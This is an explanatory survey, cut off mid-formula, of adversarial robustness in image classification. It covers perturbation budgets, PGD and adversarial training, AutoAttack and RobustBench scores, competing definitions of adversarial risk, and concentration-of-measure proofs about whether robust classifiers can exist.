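# Intrinsic robustness of image classification benchmarks: does a robust classifier exist?

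## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured on image benchmarks

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks trained on many labelled pictures, and they make few mistakes on ordinary photographs. In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a very small, carefully chosen change to a picture can make a network mislabel it, even if the network labelled the original correctly. People usually cannot tell the two pictures apart. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example, and they call a classifier robust to the extent that it keeps giving the right label despite such changes.

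RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, reports more than 3,000 papers on the subject. Classifiers have become more robust, but the best ones still misclassify a large share of slightly altered images. Perhaps nobody has found the right method yet, or perhaps the task itself prevents any classifier from doing much better. Distinguishing these possibilities requires exact definitions, starting with what counts as a slight change.

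### Norms and budgets

A digital picture is a list of numbers. A colour picture 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has 1,024 pixels, each with one number for red, one for green and one for blue, so the list is 3,072 numbers long. Each number runs from 0 (none of that colour) to 255 (the most). Researchers usually divide everything by 255 to get values between 0 and 1, which is why fractions with a denominator of 255 appear in this field.

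A list of 3,072 numbers is also a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, so two pictures have a distance between them. A norm is a rule for measuring it: it turns the list of changes δ into a single size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one number, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

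The perturbation budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation the attacker may use. The most common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8 on the 0–255 scale, or about 3% of the full range. In a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 200, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72 and blue from 192 to 208. Changing one pixel this much would almost never change the classifier's prediction, but the attacker may change every pixel at once and choose the direction of each change so that thousands of small effects add up towards the same wrong answer.

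An ℓ2 budget instead limits the total size of the change. With ε = 0.5, an attacker can change all 3,072 numbers by only about 2 steps out of 255 each, or a single number by half its range. Changing every number by the full ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, three and a half times the ℓ2 budget. A robustness score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the norm and the budget used.

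### The datasets

Robustness studies often use six image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. Fashion-MNIST has the same format but shows clothing, shoes and bags in ten classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains small colour photographs of digits on buildings. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes of animals and vehicles. CIFAR-100 has the same number of photographs at the same size, but in 100 classes, so each class has a tenth as many. The usual version of ImageNet has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Researchers typically scale them to 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 numbers per image.

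Every dataset includes a test set held out from training. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly when an attacker may alter each image within the budget. The benchmarks treat the original label as correct even after an attack, which assumes that no change within the budget alters an image's true class.

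### Adversarial training

Finding an adversarial example is an optimisation problem. A network has a loss, a number that is high when the network gives little probability to the correct label. Engineers train a network by adjusting its internal weights to bring the loss down. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the picture to push the loss up. The standard procedure is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write for the ℓ∞ norm essentially as

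$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \eta\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L\big(f_\theta(x^{(t)}), y\big)\Big).$$

Here x is the picture, y its label, f the network with weights θ, and L the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel value one step of size η in that direction, and the operation Π then brings back any value outside the budget or the valid colour range. The attacker repeats these two operations. For CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255.

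Adversarial training puts this attack inside the training loop. Before each update of the weights, the engineers attack the current network and then train it on the attacked pictures with their correct labels:

$$\min_\theta \sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x_i + \delta), y_i\big).$$

Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced adversarial training in 2014 with a one-step attack, and Aleksander Madry's group developed the PGD version in 2017. Nearly every strong entry on the leaderboards uses a method derived from it. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that adversarial training takes 3 to 30 times as much computation as ordinary training, because each update needs several extra passes through the network. It also doesn't guarantee robustness, since PGD finds a good attack but not necessarily the best one.

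Adversarial training also needs a great deal of data. After a while, the network tends to become less robust on test images even as its training loss keeps falling. The most effective remedy so far is to add millions of synthetic images from a diffusion model, the kind of system behind most image generators. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues trained one architecture on CIFAR-10 with different mixtures of real and synthetic images. Robust accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack rose from 56.9% with real images alone to 73.8% with nine synthetic images for every real one. This method needs no extra real photographs, even to train the diffusion model. Much of the shortfall in earlier classifiers therefore came from how they were trained, not from CIFAR-10 itself.

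### AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is harder to measure than clean accuracy, because a model that withstands every attack tried may still fail against another. Any robust accuracy measured with attacks is therefore an upper bound on the true value. Many early defences looked strong only because they spoiled the gradients used by the attacks they were tested against. RobustBench still lists some of these defences near the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table, including a 2020 model with 91.03% clean accuracy and 0.00% robust accuracy.

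Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a common test in 2020. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists the four. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one maximising the usual loss and the other pushing the image towards particular wrong labels. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between two labels. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square patches and keeps those that help. It doesn't use the gradient, so corrupting the gradient doesn't protect against it. An image counts as robustly classified only if the network withstands all four attacks. The settings are the same for everyone, so researchers testing their own defence cannot weaken the test by tuning it badly.

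AutoAttack lowers accuracy only modestly more than plain PGD does when a network's robustness is genuine. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports an adversarially trained ImageNet model that keeps 52.2% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack and 49.7% under AutoAttack. Small changes in protocol also shift the scores. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) attacked a fixed quarter of the CIFAR test images and reported figures about half a percentage point above the leaderboard's, so differences of that size are weak evidence that one model is more robust than another.

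### RobustBench

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues created the *RobustBench* leaderboard (2021) because published evaluations often overstated robustness. It now covers more than 120 models, with a separate table for each dataset and norm, and uses AutoAttack as the standard test. The organisers exclude defences that make random choices or run their own optimisation while classifying because, as Huang and colleagues explain, attacks designed for such defences often break them, and testing them fairly takes a lot of resources.

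Even so, a defence can score well on a fixed test because it happens to suit that test. The organisers therefore also accept results from adaptive attacks, which are designed against one particular defence, and list a "best known" robust accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. The two columns can rank defences differently. MeanSparse, a 2024 add-on by Sajjad Amini and colleagues, suppresses small variations in a trained network's internal signals. Attached to the leading CIFAR-10 network, it scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. But the suppression also obstructs the gradient. When attackers replaced the obstructing part with a smooth approximation, the score fell to 73.10%, below the 73.71% of the same network without the add-on. The same approach lowered the add-on's CIFAR-100 score from 44.78% to 42.25%, according to RobustBench. MeanSparse still comes first in rankings that use only the AutoAttack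 column.

### The best scores in late 2026

The RobustBench leaderboard has fallen behind the literature. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 RobustBench models with ordinary classifiers in *VanillaBench* and found in July that the newest model listed dated from 2024. The top model for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ is still a network by Brian Bartoldson and colleagues, trained with 300 million synthetic images, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The top model for CIFAR-100 has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy.

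Wu and colleagues surpassed both with a vision transformer, an architecture that most researchers had thought unsuitable for such small datasets. On ImageNet, Wang and colleagues trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion web images and reached 71.0%, up from the previous record of 59.6%. The table lists the highest published figures, all under AutoAttack, alongside the best clean accuracy that Bunzel found for any classifier without adversarial training.

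| Dataset | Norm and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy, same model | Best ordinary clean accuracy | Source of robust model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% | 99.50% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.5 | 86.06% | 97.00% | 99.50% | Wu and colleagues |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 44.07% | 82.45% | 96.08% | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 71.0% | 83.9% | 91.00% | Wang and colleagues |

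The table leaves out MeanSparse. Its AutoAttack score of 87.28% on CIFAR-10 under ℓ2 is nominally higher than the one shown, but a drop like those in its ℓ∞ scores would put it below that entry. The ImageNet figure comes from 5,000 validation images, following the RobustBench convention. The ImageNet perturbation budget is half the CIFAR one, so the higher score does not mean ImageNet is easier.

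On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network scores 94.78% on clean images and 0.0% under ℓ∞ attack. Madry's group reached 44.04% under attack in 2018, the best entry of late 2020 reached 65.87%, and a 2023 entry reached 70.69%. Gains since then have been smaller and have taken more computation. Wu and colleagues improved on Bartoldson's network by just over one point, using 10,000 passes over the training data. In February 2026, Huang and colleagues improved the standard training method by also teaching the classifier to imitate the internal signals of a diffusion model, which raised a smaller transformer from 71.31% to 72.03%. On ImageNet, by contrast, Wang and colleagues saw no sign of gains levelling off as they added data and computing power.

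Robust models are also less accurate on ordinary images. Across the 98 robust models for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, Bunzel found that clean accuracy was on average 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier. Part of the gap arises because the robust models use older architectures. Their clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design, though for more than half of the models Bunzel had to use a related design because nobody had published a figure for the exact one.

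Robust accuracy is well below clean accuracy in every case in the table, by 11 points in the mildest case and by 38 on CIFAR-100. The gains from synthetic data and scale suggest that the methods are responsible for this gap, but the slowing progress on CIFAR-10 could mean that the task itself imposes a limit and that it is near. Neither observation is conclusive, because each score describes one classifier, and even a thousand classifiers that fail under attack do not rule out another that would succeed. Deciding between the two explanations requires knowing the task's intrinsic robustness, which is the highest robustness that any classifier in a stated family can reach. A value near 75% for CIFAR-10 would mean that current classifiers are close to the limit, while a value near 100% would mean that a far better classifier exists but nobody has found it.

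## What it means for a robust classifier to exist

A task's intrinsic robustness depends on what counts as a successful attack, and the definitions in use can disagree. They agree when an attack never changes an image's true class, which the benchmarks assume and which is reasonable for most photographs. However, a proof that no robust classifier exists has to cover inputs near the border between two classes, where the choice of definition can determine whether a robust classifier exists.

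### Three definitions of an adversarial example

Write x for the original input, x′ for an altered input within distance ε of it, h for the classifier and c for the ground truth, the function that gives every input its correct label. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sorted the definitions in the literature by what they compare h(x′) with:

- Error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′). The classifier mislabels the altered input, judged by the altered input's own true label.
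- Prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x). The classifier changes its answer, whether or not either answer is correct.
- Corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x). The classifier's answer departs from the true label of the original input.

For each definition, the adversarial risk is the probability that a randomly drawn x has at least one such x′ within the allowed perturbation. Suppose a classifier correctly reads a handwritten 4, and an attacker then alters the image so much that it really becomes a 9. If the classifier now answers "9", it is right under the error-region definition but wrong under the other two. If it still answers "4", it is wrong only under the error-region definition.

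All three definitions agree if two conditions hold for every input. The first, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that no change within the budget alters the true label, so c(x′) = c(x). This makes the error-region and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent. The second is initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions equivalent.

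If the conditions fail for only some inputs, the definitions differ by a limited amount. The error-region and corrupted-instance risks differ by at most the share of inputs that lie within ε of a change in the true label. The corrupted-instance and prediction-change risks differ by at most the classifier's ordinary risk, which is about 4% for the best robust CIFAR-10 model. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) accordingly treats the definitions as nearly equivalent in practice.

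Benchmarks use the corrupted-instance definition because it requires only the label of the original image. The error-region definition requires the true label of every image the attacker might produce, which no dataset supplies. But under the corrupted-instance definition, a classifier that is always correct can still have the maximum risk. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with parity. Each input is a string of bits, and the label records whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd. Flipping any one of those bits changes the true label, so if the attacker can flip one bit, the ground truth has a corrupted-instance risk of 1.

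The prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions can also make a classifier look more robust than it is. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that answer "yes" only if certain bits are all 1, with inputs drawn uniformly at random. Suppose the true rule requires 10 bits, and the learned rule requires those 10 and 90 more. The learned rule is wrong on only about one input in a thousand. In a typical input, about 50 of its 100 bits are 0, so an attacker needs about 50 flips to change its answer from "no" to "yes". But the attacker can cause a mistake with about 5 flips, by setting all 10 of the true rule's bits to 1. The correct answer is then "yes", but the learned rule still answers "no". FIND-S, a standard algorithm for learning such rules, often produces overlong rules like this one.

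### A worked example

In a simple example, x is drawn uniformly from the interval [−1, 1], its true label is its sign, and ε = 0.1. A subinterval of length L then has probability L/2.

A classifier identical to the ground truth makes no mistakes, so its error-region risk is 0. But an attacker can push any x between −0.1 and 0.1 across zero, so that the classifier's output no longer matches the original label. This interval has length 0.2, so the corrupted-instance risk is 0.1.

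A classifier with risk 0.025 makes mistakes over a total length of 0.05. If the mistakes fill [0.95, 1], an attacker can reach them from anywhere in [0.85, 1], so the error-region risk is 0.075. If they fill [0, 0.05], the attacker can reach them from anywhere in [−0.1, 0.15], and the error-region risk is 0.125. Mistakes at one end of the interval are the least exposed because an attacker can approach them from only one direction. Splitting the mistakes into several pieces adds more edges from which an attacker can reach them.

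| Classifier | Risk | Error region | Prediction change | Corrupted instance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong on [0.95, 1] | 0.025 | 0.075 | 0.175 | 0.175 |
| Wrong on [0, 0.05] | 0.025 | 0.125 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.5 |

The two classifiers with risk 0.025 rank in opposite orders under the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions. The one that errs on [0, 0.05] has moved its threshold from 0 to 0.05. This does not increase its corrupted-instance risk, because positive inputs become easier to attack and negative inputs become harder to attack by the same amount. Under the error-region definition, it is the worse of the two. Prediction change ranks the constant classifier first, which is a good reason not to use that definition alone, but it can still be useful. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial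 Attacks* (2026) shows that the amount by which a classifier's corrupted-instance risk exceeds the lowest possible ordinary risk equals, up to constant factors, its ordinary excess risk plus its probability of a prediction change.

### Intrinsic robustness and imperfect classifiers

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, adopted the error-region definition and used it to define intrinsic robustness. For a classifier f, and for a family F of classifiers,

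$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(f,c)=\Pr_x\big[\exists\,x' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } x:\ f(x')\neq c(x')\big],$$

$$\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(F,c)=1-\inf_{f\in F}\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(f,c).$$

The infimum, written inf, is the greatest lower bound: the lowest adversarial risk that classifiers in F reach or come arbitrarily close to.

If F contains every classifier, intrinsic robustness is 1 for every task, norm and budget. This is because the ground truth is itself a function from inputs to labels, so it belongs to F, and its adversarial risk is 0. A perfectly robust classifier therefore always exists in this sense, but this doesn't help anyone build one.

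Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore restrict F to imperfect classifiers, those with risk at least α. This confines the question to classifiers like those already trained on these datasets, all of which make some mistakes. Zhang and Evans (2021) write in *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* that researchers set α to a small constant that reflects the best error rates achieved so far. A limit obtained this way does not apply to a future classifier whose risk is below α.

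Part of the limit follows immediately. The attacker may leave the input alone, so every input that the classifier already gets wrong counts towards its adversarial risk:

$$\mathrm{AdvRisk}_\varepsilon(f,c)\ \ge\ \mathrm{Risk}(f,c)\ \ge\ \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(F_\alpha,c)\ \le\ 1-\alpha.$$

This ceiling explains little of the error under attack on the benchmarks. Setting α to the error rate of the best robust CIFAR-10 model under ℓ∞ gives a ceiling of 95.76%. Under attack, that model gets about 25% of images wrong, and only about 4 of those 25 points are mistakes it also makes without an attack. Setting α to the 0.5% error of the best ordinary classifier raises the ceiling to 99.5%. Lowering α enlarges the family, so the ceiling applies to more classifiers but is a weaker limit.

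In the interval example with α = 0.025, the ceiling is 0.975 and the intrinsic robustness is 0.925. The difference of 0.05 is the probability that the error region gains when it grows by ε, and the impossibility proofs put a lower bound on this gain. For any small α, the intrinsic robustness is 0.95 − α. As α shrinks, it approaches 0.95 rather than 1, because even a tiny error region at the end of the interval is within ε of 5% of inputs.

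In some tasks, even perfect accuracy on the data doesn't guarantee robustness. Gourdeau and colleagues describe a distribution over bit strings in which the first two bits are always equal. The true label is the first bit, and a classifier outputs the second. It never errs on an input drawn from the distribution, but flipping either bit produces a mistake, so its error-region risk is 1. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) makes the related point that a classifier that is optimal on the data can still have adversarial examples outside the region the data occupy. This matters for images because an altered photograph need not resemble anything a camera would produce.

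The imperfect family also contains classifiers that nobody would train. In the interval example, the most robust one errs on [0.95, 1], the region farthest from the border at zero, and a trained classifier would be least likely to err there. The limit of 0.925 is therefore optimistic. Zhang and Evans make the same objection to limits of this kind in general.

### A rare class and a constant classifier

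Unbalanced classes expose a further weakness. If the interval and budget stay the same but only inputs above 0.98 are positive, positives make up 1% of the data. A classifier that always answers "negative" then has a risk of 0.01, a prediction-change risk of 0 and a corrupted-instance risk of 0.01. The ground truth has a corrupted-instance risk of 0.06, because an attacker can push any input in [0.88, 1] across the border. Under corrupted-instance risk, the definition the benchmarks use, ignoring the rare class is therefore six times safer than labelling every input correctly.

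Under the error-region definition, the ground truth again has the lowest adversarial risk, at 0 against 0.06 for the constant classifier. Restricting the family to classifiers with risk at least 0.01 excludes the ground truth but keeps the constant classifier. The constant classifier's errors fill one end of the interval, where perturbations can reach them from only one side, so its adversarial risk of 0.06 is the lowest in the family. The intrinsic robustness of this task is therefore 0.94, and a classifier that has learned nothing about the inputs attains it. If every negative input lay more than ε from the positive region, the constant classifier would reach the 1 − α ceiling.

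CIFAR-10 has ten classes of equal size, so a constant classifier there is wrong 90% of the time, but a milder version of the problem remains. A classifier that called every truck an automobile and got everything else right would have risk 0.1. If trucks lay far enough from the other classes, its adversarial risk would also be 0.1, far below that of any real CIFAR-10 classifier. A classifier can therefore be highly robust on average and still fail completely on one class. Requiring low risk on each class separately would exclude such classifiers, but the standard definition of intrinsic robustness does not require this.

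### Existence, attainment and training

The question of whether a robust classifier exists can mean whether any classifier has low adversarial risk, whether some classifier attains the lowest possible adversarial risk, or whether training can find such a classifier. A positive answer to one of these questions doesn't imply a positive answer to the next.

Whether low adversarial risk is possible depends on the definition and the family of classifiers. Under the error-region definition, it is trivially possible if the family includes all classifiers. If the family includes only imperfect classifiers, it depends on how much their error regions must grow. Under the corrupted-instance definition, the question is nontrivial even with no restriction on the family, because the ground truth is no longer automatically optimal. In the original interval example, with the border at zero, the lowest possible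 risk is 0.1. It cannot be lower because each x in (−0.2, 0) can be paired with x + 0.2, and the attacker can move both to their midpoint, where the classifier must give a single answer that is wrong for one of them. The attacker therefore succeeds on at least half of the interval (−0.2, 0.2), and that half has probability 0.1.

The ground truth attains 0.1 here, but in general a minimum isn't guaranteed to exist. Adversarial risk might behave like the function 1/x², which gets arbitrarily close to 0 without reaching it. Ordinary risk always has a minimum, which the Bayes classifier attains by picking the most probable label at each input separately. This method fails for adversarial risk because the label given at one point affects the outcome for every input within ε of it.

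Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2021), in *On the Existence of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier (Extended Version)*, proved that a classifier minimising adversarial risk exists for two classes under the corrupted-instance definition, with the budget measured in any norm. They call such a minimiser an adversarial Bayes classifier. Their proof takes a sequence of classifiers whose adversarial risks approach the infimum and represents each classifier by the set of inputs it labels positive. They extract a subsequence of these sets whose ε-expansions converge, except on a set of zero volume. They then use the subsequence to build a single classifier and show that its adversarial risk equals the infimum.

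The theorem requires at least one class to place no probability on sets of zero volume. The first published version omitted this condition, and the extended version corrects the omission. Awasthi and colleagues also showed that one can choose the minimiser so that every input it labels positive lies in some ball of radius ε (the attacker's maximum perturbation) that it labels entirely positive.

With more than two classes, a classifier may need to answer at random to minimise adversarial risk. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2023) proved that a minimiser exists for any number of classes if classifiers may output probabilities. For two classes, a classifier that gives definite answers does just as well. For an example with three, suppose equally likely classes lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle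 with sides slightly shorter than 2ε in the ℓ2 norm. An attacker can move any two of them to a common point, but not all three. A classifier with definite answers can protect only one class, so its adversarial risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that guesses evenly between the two possible classes wherever they overlap lowers the risk to 1/2. A lower bound on risk computed over probabilistic classifiers still holds for the models on RobustBench, which make no random choices, but it may be lower than any of them can reach.

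The lowest possible adversarial risk can also jump when the data or the attacker's budget changes slightly. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally likely classes at points where an attacker with ε = 1 can just bring all three together, which makes the minimum risk 2/3. Moving one class outwards even slightly puts it out of reach of the others and lowers the minimum to 1/3. García Trillos and colleagues give an example with two equally likely classes at points exactly 2ε apart. The minimum is 1/2 when the attacker may use the full budget and 0 when every change must be strictly smaller than ε. They prove that these two versions of the budget can give different minimums for at most countably many values of ε, so such an exact coincidence is unlikely in real data. The jumps still complicate estimates from a finite sample, and Kim and Kwon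 avoid them by replacing the hard limit on distance with a penalty that rises smoothly with distance.

None of these theorems provides a training method. They cover every function from inputs to labels, a much larger family than the functions neural networks compute. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, point out that the minimum adversarial risk over all classifiers is therefore a lower bound for any narrower family, but that the best network's risk may be much higher. Mahloujifar and colleagues add that finding an optimally robust classifier may be much harder than showing that one could exist, or even infeasible.

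Training can fail to find a robust classifier when there are several minimisers. In the original interval example, every threshold between −0.1 and 0.1 has the minimum corrupted-instance risk of 0.1, but a classifier that alternates between labels there can do worse. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (2025) reports that, for a group of training losses that includes the convex ones, minimising the loss is guaranteed to minimise adversarial risk only if every classifier between two minimisers is also a minimiser. The interval example fails this condition, so minimising such a loss perfectly with unlimited data would not guarantee a robust classifier.

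## Concentration of measure and the proofs that robust classifiers cannot exist

The most robust imperfect classifier is the one whose error region gains the least probability when it grows by ε. How small that gain can be depends on the distribution of the inputs. For many distributions in high dimensions, expanding any region of noticeable probability by a short distance makes it cover nearly all of the probability. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and between 2018 and 2020 several groups used it to prove that no robust classifier exists for various kinds of inputs, though it is much less clear that photographs are among them.

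### The concentration function

Write μ(E) for the probability of a set E, and E_ε for its ε-expansion, which is E together with every point within distance ε of it. Mahloujifar and colleagues, who introduced intrinsic robustness in 2019, define the concentration function as

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\inf\{\mu(E_\varepsilon) : \mu(E)\ge\alpha\}.$$

This is the smallest probability an expanded set can have if the original set has probability at least α. The older mathematical definition covers only α = 1/2.

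Let E be the error region of a classifier f. Under the error-region definition, an attack on x succeeds exactly when some x′ within ε of x lies in E, that is, when x lies in E_ε. The adversarial risk of f is therefore μ(E_ε). If f has risk at least α, then μ(E) ≥ α, so its adversarial risk is at least h.

For the other direction, take any set E with probability at least α. A classifier that gives the correct label outside E and a wrong label inside it belongs to the imperfect family, and its adversarial risk is μ(E_ε). Every set that h considers is thus the error region of some imperfect classifier, so

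$$\mathrm{Rob}_\varepsilon(F_\alpha,c)=1-h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon).$$

The ground truth c appears only on the left, so for this family intrinsic robustness depends only on the input distribution, the norm, α and ε. Relabelling every image at random would leave it unchanged, which makes it much easier to study.

In the interval example, h is only α + 0.05, so that distribution is not concentrated. High-dimensional distributions can behave very differently.

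### The Gaussian case

Suppose each input has n coordinates, drawn independently from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and measure distance in the ℓ2 norm. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a single draw falls below t, and Φ⁻¹ for the inverse function. In the 1970s, Christer Borell, and Vladimir Sudakov with Boris Tsirelson, proved the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality:

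$$\mu(E_\varepsilon)\ \ge\ \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu(E))+\varepsilon\big).$$

Half-spaces, the sets of all points on one side of a flat boundary, attain equality. This gives the concentration function exactly:

$$h(\mu,\alpha,\varepsilon)=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha)+\varepsilon\big).$$

In the half-space case, the points whose first coordinate is below −2.33 have a total probability of 0.01. The points within ε of that half-space are those whose first coordinate is below −2.33 + ε, so their probability depends only on that coordinate. For α = 0.01, h is about 0.09 at ε = 1, 0.75 at ε = 3 and 0.996 at ε = 5.

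The dimension n does not appear in the formula, but a typical input has length about √n. For n = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, that length is 28. A perturbation of length 5, less than a fifth of that, is enough to move all but 0.4% of inputs into the error region of any classifier with 1% risk. For n = 150,528, the number of coordinates in an ImageNet image, the typical length is 388, and the same perturbation is about 1.3% of it.

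A typical point is far from the centre because small deviations in hundreds of directions add up, but in any one direction it is usually only about 1 from the centre. A flat boundary with 1% of the probability behind it is 2.33 from the centre, and an attacker can reach it by moving in only one direction. Other shapes of error region are worse for the classifier. In 784 dimensions, a ball around the centre with probability 0.01 has a radius of about 26.3, and expanding it by 3 raises its probability to 0.97, compared with 0.75 for the half-space behind the flat boundary.

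Lowering the classifier's risk makes it more robust, but only slowly. At 1% risk, an attacker needs a budget of 2.33 to succeed on half of all inputs. At a risk of one in a million, the attacker needs 4.75, so cutting the risk by a factor of ten thousand only about doubles the budget.

The scale and the norm also matter. If each coordinate has standard deviation σ, then ε/σ replaces ε in the formula. Suppose every value in a CIFAR-10 image varied independently with a standard deviation of 0.25. Under the ℓ2 budget of 0.5, a classifier with 1% risk would have an adversarial risk of at least 37%. Under the ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, a classifier with the same 1% risk could have an adversarial risk of just 1.4% if its errors were exactly the images whose first coordinate exceeds some threshold, because an attacker can move that coordinate by only an eighth of its standard deviation. So even for this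 highly concentrated distribution, concentration does not prevent robustness at the budget that benchmarks use most.

### Two concentric spheres

The first of these proofs to attract wide attention concerned an artificial task in which a classifier has to tell which of two concentric spheres a point is on. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first called *Adversarial Spheres*), drew inputs uniformly from spheres of radius 1 and 1.3.

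They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points in 500 dimensions and found no errors when they tested it on 20 million more. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, keeping each point on its own sphere so that its true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest pair among 10,000 random points on that sphere was 1.25 apart.

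Gilmer and colleagues' theorem explains how errors can be this rare and this close at once. If a classifier has accuracy p on the inner sphere, with p at least 1/2, then the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest error is at most of the order of

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality for the sphere. A cap (the part of the sphere that a half-space cuts off) is farther from the sphere's other points, on average, than any other error region of the same probability. In high dimensions nearly all of a sphere's area is close to its equator, so even a cap with 1% of the area reaches almost to the equator. In 500 dimensions, a 1% error rate limits the average distance to the nearest error to about 0.10. An error rate of one in ten million would allow about 0.23, so the trained network's 0.18 is not far from the best possible.

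Gilmer and colleagues also trained 60 networks of three designs on different amounts of data. Whenever a network's error rate was high enough to measure, its errors were about as far from typical points as the theorem permits, so making a network more robust on this task requires making it more accurate.

The theorem does not rule out a robust classifier for the spheres. A rule that compares a point's length with 1.15 makes no mistakes and withstands every perturbation shorter than 0.15. Gilmer and colleagues found such a solution by training a simpler network, whose decision boundary is an ellipsoid, on unlimited data. With only a million training points, the same kind of network made no errors on 20 million test points, but its boundary was wrong along most of the 500 axes and it had adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) later gave another method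 that, with high probability, produces a near-perfect robust classifier for the spheres from a modest amount of data. The theorem covers only classifiers that make errors, although Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe it as covering even an optimal one.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether MNIST has a similar limit. They took a half-space whose boundary was perpendicular to the direction in which the images vary most, and placed the boundary so that the half-space contained 1% of the images. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For an ordinary network with 0.7% error, the average distance from an image to the nearest error was only 1.3. A sphere is the same in every direction, but MNIST images are stretched out along a few directions, so an error region can be far from most of them. The half-space shows that MNIST has no limit as severe as the one for the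 spheres, although it is not the error region of any trained network.

### Any concentrated distribution

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, removed the dependence on a particular shape. They assume only that sets with probability 1/2 expand quickly. Write a(b) = 1 − h(μ, 1/2, b) for the largest probability that can remain farther than b from such a set. Their theorem has two steps:

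- If the classifier's risk exceeds a(b₁), then a budget of b₁ raises the adversarial risk above 1/2.
- A further budget of b₂ raises it to at least 1 − a(b₂).

The proof of the first step is by contradiction. Suppose the b₁-expansion of the error region E had probability 1/2 or less. The set S of all inputs outside that expansion would then have probability at least 1/2. Expanding S by b₁ would leave out a set of probability at most a(b₁), which is less than the probability of E, so the expanded S would overlap E. Some point of S would then be within b₁ of E, which is impossible because S contains only points farther away. The second step follows by expanding the b₁-expansion of E again, since it has probability above 1/2.

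The theorem applies to what mathematicians call normal Lévy families. These are sequences of distributions, one for each dimension n, in which a(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂b²n) for some constants k₁ and k₂, with distances scaled so that typical points are about 1 apart. For a classifier with risk α, the budgets

$$b_1>\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\alpha)}{k_2 n}},\qquad b_2=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(k_1/\gamma)}{k_2 n}}$$

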